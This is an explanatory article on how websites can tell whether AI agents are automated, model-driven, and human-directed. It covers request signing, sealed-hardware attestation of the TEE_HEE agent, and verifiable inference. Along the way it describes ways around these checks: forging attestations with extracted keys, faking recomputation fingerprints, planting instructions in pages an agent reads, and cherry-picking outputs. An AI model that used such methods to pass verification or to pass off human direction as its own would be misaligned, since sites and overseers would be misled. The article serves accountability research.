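In *The age of agents*, Lee defines Cloudflare's "signed agents" as agents that an end user generally directs and whose platform signs their requests. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two supply remote browsers that customers control. Such a service can sign a request whether a model or a script chose it. If the service lets customers take over the browser by hand, it may also sign the requests their clicks produce.

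A working group of the IETF, the organization that develops the internet's technical standards, is writing this one. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the end user behind an agent and developing ways to tell unsigned bots from other visitors. It also excludes interfaces that aren't meant for people, such as the API through which agents use Moltbook. Moltbook could still check signatures, but the group isn't designing the standard for that purpose.

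*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a position paper that Cloudflare published in November 2026. Cloudflare argues that a site should be able to recognize users who come through an agent and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly. One new tool, a Hashed User ID, lets a site block one abusive customer of an agent service without blocking the rest.

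An ID like this could help a forum limit how many agents each person runs, if the agent service assigns the IDs honestly and people can't easily open extra accounts. It wouldn't show what the person told the agents to say. Some engineers would prefer sites to learn less about who is visiting. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites admit bots and limit their requests without linking each request to a particular sender.

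### How widely agents sign their requests

Companies already use Web Bot Auth, although it is still a draft. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. The working group had planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, but it did not adopt a draft until September 1.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six disguised their traffic to look as if it came from an ordinary person's browser.

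More companies have started signing requests since then, though often on a small scale. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Google signs only some requests from its agent and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, but that few carried a signature by the end of that month.

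A site that required signatures today would turn away many genuine agents. Meunier and Major emphasize that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is human, automated or trying to hide. A valid signature doesn't guarantee good conduct, so Cloudflare now continuously checks whether the bots it has verified respect sites' stated preferences (Cloudflare, *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026).

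### How sealed hardware attests a program

A signature identifies who holds a key, and sealed hardware can provide evidence of which program is using that key. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor designed so that nobody, including the computer's owner, can read or change what runs inside it.

The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about the program. It computes a hash of the software as it loads, and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. To check the statement, a verifier does the following:

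1. Read the program's published source code to find out what it does.
2. Build the program from that code and compute its hash.
3. Compare this hash with the one in the attestation.
4. Check the manufacturer's signature, and that the processor's own software is up to date.

If everything matches, the verifier knows which program is running without having to trust the computer's owner. It still has to trust the manufacturer, the hardware's defenses and whoever reviewed the code. The review matters because a program that posts whatever its owner types can also have a valid attestation.

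The Azuki team, which runs a digital art collection, used sealed hardware in almost this way in October 2024. With help from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organization, it let a fan post from the X account of a character named Bobu. *Using TEEs for Social* (2024) explains that the sealed program limited the fan to one post, although X's access token had no such limit. The attestation covered the rule about posting, but a person still wrote the post.

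### An agent with sole control of its accounts

Later in 2024, members of Flashbots and the AI company Nous Research used sealed hardware to try to keep people out of an agent's accounts. Their agent, TEE_HEE, had its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that a developer who knows an agent's password can post in its name without anyone noticing, and that nobody can verify a developer's promise to forget the password.

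The wallet was simple, because the sealed program could generate its private key and never release it. The X account was harder, since X gives people several ways to get back into an account. The program closed them one at a time:

1. The team gave the program the address and password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
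2. It logged in to X with the password the team had supplied and changed that one too.
3. It linked the X account to the email account from the first step, so the team could not use a password-reset message to get back in.
4. It removed any linked phone number and connected apps, and ended every other login session.
5. It obtained an access token that let it read, post and use direct messages.

Immediately after the password change, the processor produced an attestation that included the hash of the whole software image and the name of the X account. The program was written to request an attestation only after it had taken over the account, so a valid one with that name was evidence that the team no longer knew the password.

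This is much stronger evidence than a timed test, because the attestation applied to the program that controlled the account from then on. The system had no remote login, and according to Nous Research an administrator could only stop it, not inspect or influence it. A person therefore could not start typing in the agent's place after it passed a check.

### What people could still influence

The team made most of the important decisions before the program started. They chose the model, wrote the program and set it to post every 30 minutes. Publishing the code let readers look for any instructions the team had given the model, which is an advantage over an ordinary agent, but those instructions would still apply after the team lost the password.

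The attestation covered everything except the step in which a model was supposed to write the post, because the model ran outside the sealed hardware. The program sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and Nous Research acknowledges that the team relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have returned text written by a person, and the sealed program would have posted it.

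Incoming messages were another possible way for people to influence what the program wrote. Its access token allowed it to read posts and direct messages, and if an agent shows these to its model, strangers can affect its output. Its developers can do this too, using an account that nobody connects with them. Sealing the hardware doesn't prevent either, because the program is working as designed when it reads a message.

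If the developers change the program, its hash changes, and readers have to examine the new code before they can rely on the new attestation. Most readers have to trust someone else to do this. Even the first check was harder than it should have been because the article had "TODO" in place of several links readers would need, although it did link to the code and the attested measurement at the end.

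The team also planned to regain control seven days after the launch, when the program would print the account's credentials in a log that an administrator could read. At one post every 30 minutes, the program would make at most 336 posts while it had sole control. Anyone studying the account would have to discard all later posts or trust the team again. Even during those seven days, staff at X or the email service could presumably have reset a password.

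Finally, an attacker may be able to break the hardware's protection. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a device costing less than $1,000 to its memory and extract the keys used for attestation. The attack worked on Intel's TDX, the technology that TEE_HEE used. An owner with such a key could forge an attestation for a program that was not sealed. This is a particular concern for agents because the person with the most reason to cheat may also have physical access to the machine. Running the agent in a data center that its owner cannot enter would reduce the risk.

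The experiment made it hard for the developers to give the agent new instructions during the first week, but they had written the original ones. Nous Research therefore overstates what this kind of attestation can establish when it concludes that an agent without it is only "a very sophisticated puppet".

### Later agents in sealed hardware

More recent projects have made it easier to give an agent its own property, but they do little to establish who directs it. *Ensemble* describes a 2026 agent that controls a wallet and a name in ENS, a directory of names for cryptocurrency addresses. The agent changed its own directory entry by signing the change from its wallet, and later revoked its own authority to act. The developer presents this as done without an operator, but also says the change was made "via natural language", which suggests that someone asked for it. Others cannot yet easily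 set up their own copy, because the wallet depends on a sealed-hardware program with restricted access.

EigenCloud rents out sealed computing, and its *The sovereign* lists several agents that run on the service. They include one that turns anonymous tips into news reports, one that fills in tax forms, and Alfred, a personal assistant built with OpenClaw. For at least the first two, sealed hardware mainly protects the privacy of the people who send in information. Alfred would be a directed agent even if all its hardware were secure, because a personal assistant is supposed to follow its owner's orders.

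### Proving that a model produced a text

TEE_HEE's developers had to trust an outside service to run the model. A provider can reduce the need for this trust with *verifiable inference*, evidence that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The simplest version is a signed record of the input and output, but it still relies on the provider's honesty. Cryptographic proofs and recomputation let the verifier check the provider's claim.

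For a cryptographic proof, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. This is a short string, much like a hash, that fixes the parameters without revealing them. After running the model, the provider generates a proof that the committed parameters and the stated input produce the stated output. The verifier can check this proof with far less work than running the model, and without seeing the parameters.

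Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. That is nearly 60 times the 15 seconds aCAPTCHA allows for an answer. Proof systems have probably become faster since 2024, but the models behind today's best agents are probably also much larger. Proofs may be practical for an occasional important document, but would not be for every comment on a busy forum.

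Recomputation takes less computing power. The verifier runs the same model on the same input and checks whether the result matches. Comparing the two texts is not enough, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything that follows.

Verifiers can avoid much of this problem by giving the model both the input and the claimed output, which is also much faster than having it write the output again. In *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it writes. The verifier recomputes the values and compares them, allowing for small rounding differences. The fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 text tokens, so a 100-word post needs about 1.3 kilobytes.

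Checking such a post would cost about two cents at OpenAI's input price for GPT-6 Astra if the agent had read 2,000 text tokens before writing it. A forum that checked one post in 20 at random would spend about a tenth of a cent per post. These rough estimates are based only on the input price. Random checks would be enough to catch an operator who regularly substitutes another model, but not one who does it once.

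To check a model's output by recomputing it, the verifier needs the model's parameters. Anyone can get these for an open model. For closed models, such as those whose parameters OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, the verifier has to rely on the provider or on an auditor with access.

A person could also pass a recomputation check with a post they wrote themselves, by having the model process it as if the model had written it and saving the resulting fingerprint. The internal values would match because the model did process those words. The verifier must therefore also check that the model would have chosen each text token. This requires knowing how the provider made the random choices, or at least rejecting text that the model would have been very unlikely to write.

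### Why the prompt matters

Even a perfect proof establishes only that the model produced the text from the input. Suppose an owner writes a post and gives it to a model with the prompt "Repeat the following text exactly". The model repeats the post, and the provider can prove that its model produced every word. Under Xu and Li's definition, a language model took part, even though the owner wrote the post.

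Some cryptographic proofs can hide the input as well as the model's parameters, which protects the owner's privacy but also hides any instruction to repeat a given text. The verifier can learn about human direction only by seeing the prompt or restricting what it may contain. Here, the prompt means everything the model received, including the agent's stored notes and any web pages it had read.

| What the verifier requires | What a person can still do |
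|---|---|
| A proof with a hidden prompt | Dictate the whole post |
| A proof with the full prompt disclosed | Give instructions openly, or plant them in a page or message that the agent reads |
| A fixed public prompt, with only messages from the forum added | Post a message from another account to influence the agent, or choose among several outputs |

An owner can influence what is posted without writing any of it, by generating many replies and choosing one. If one in 20 of a model's replies would support the owner's position, an owner who generates 60 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one that does. The chosen reply would still have a valid proof. A forum could prevent this by allowing one reply to each message and fixing the model's random choices in advance, for example by deriving them from a number that the forum publishes after the message appears. The owner could then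 decide only whether to post the reply.

Disclosing the full prompt is unrealistic for most agents. A personal assistant's prompt may include its owner's email, calendar and plans, and a company would not want to publish its purchasing agent's instructions. A fixed prompt avoids the privacy problem but leaves the owner almost nothing to decide, which defeats the purpose of having one's own agent. It suits research best, but researchers who can impose a fixed prompt would often find it simpler to run the agents themselves.

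### Comparing the evidence

The methods can be combined. A program in sealed hardware could send a fixed prompt to a model that also runs in sealed hardware, post the first reply, and sign the request with a key that identifies the company responsible. This would answer most of the questions a forum might have, but the forum would have to trust several companies and find someone to read the code. The table shows what each method establishes by itself, assuming that nobody has stolen the keys or broken the hardware. The timed test in the table is a reading test such as aCAPTCHA, with questions that scripts cannot answer.

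| Evidence | Is the visitor automated? | Does a language model take part? | Which operator sent it? | Does a human direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reading test | Yes, while it answers the test | Yes, while it answers the test | Not shown | Not shown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Not shown, since a person may control the signing software | Not shown | Shows which domain vouches for the request, but not which customer sent it | Not shown |
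| Attestation from sealed hardware | Yes, for whatever the attested program does | Only if the model is also sealed or its output is proved | Not shown | Can rule out new orders, except through messages the program accepts; the original instructions remain |
| Proof of model output | Not shown, since a person can post the text by hand | Yes, for the text that the proof covers | Not shown | Not shown unless the verifier knows the whole prompt, and even then a person may have chosen among outputs |
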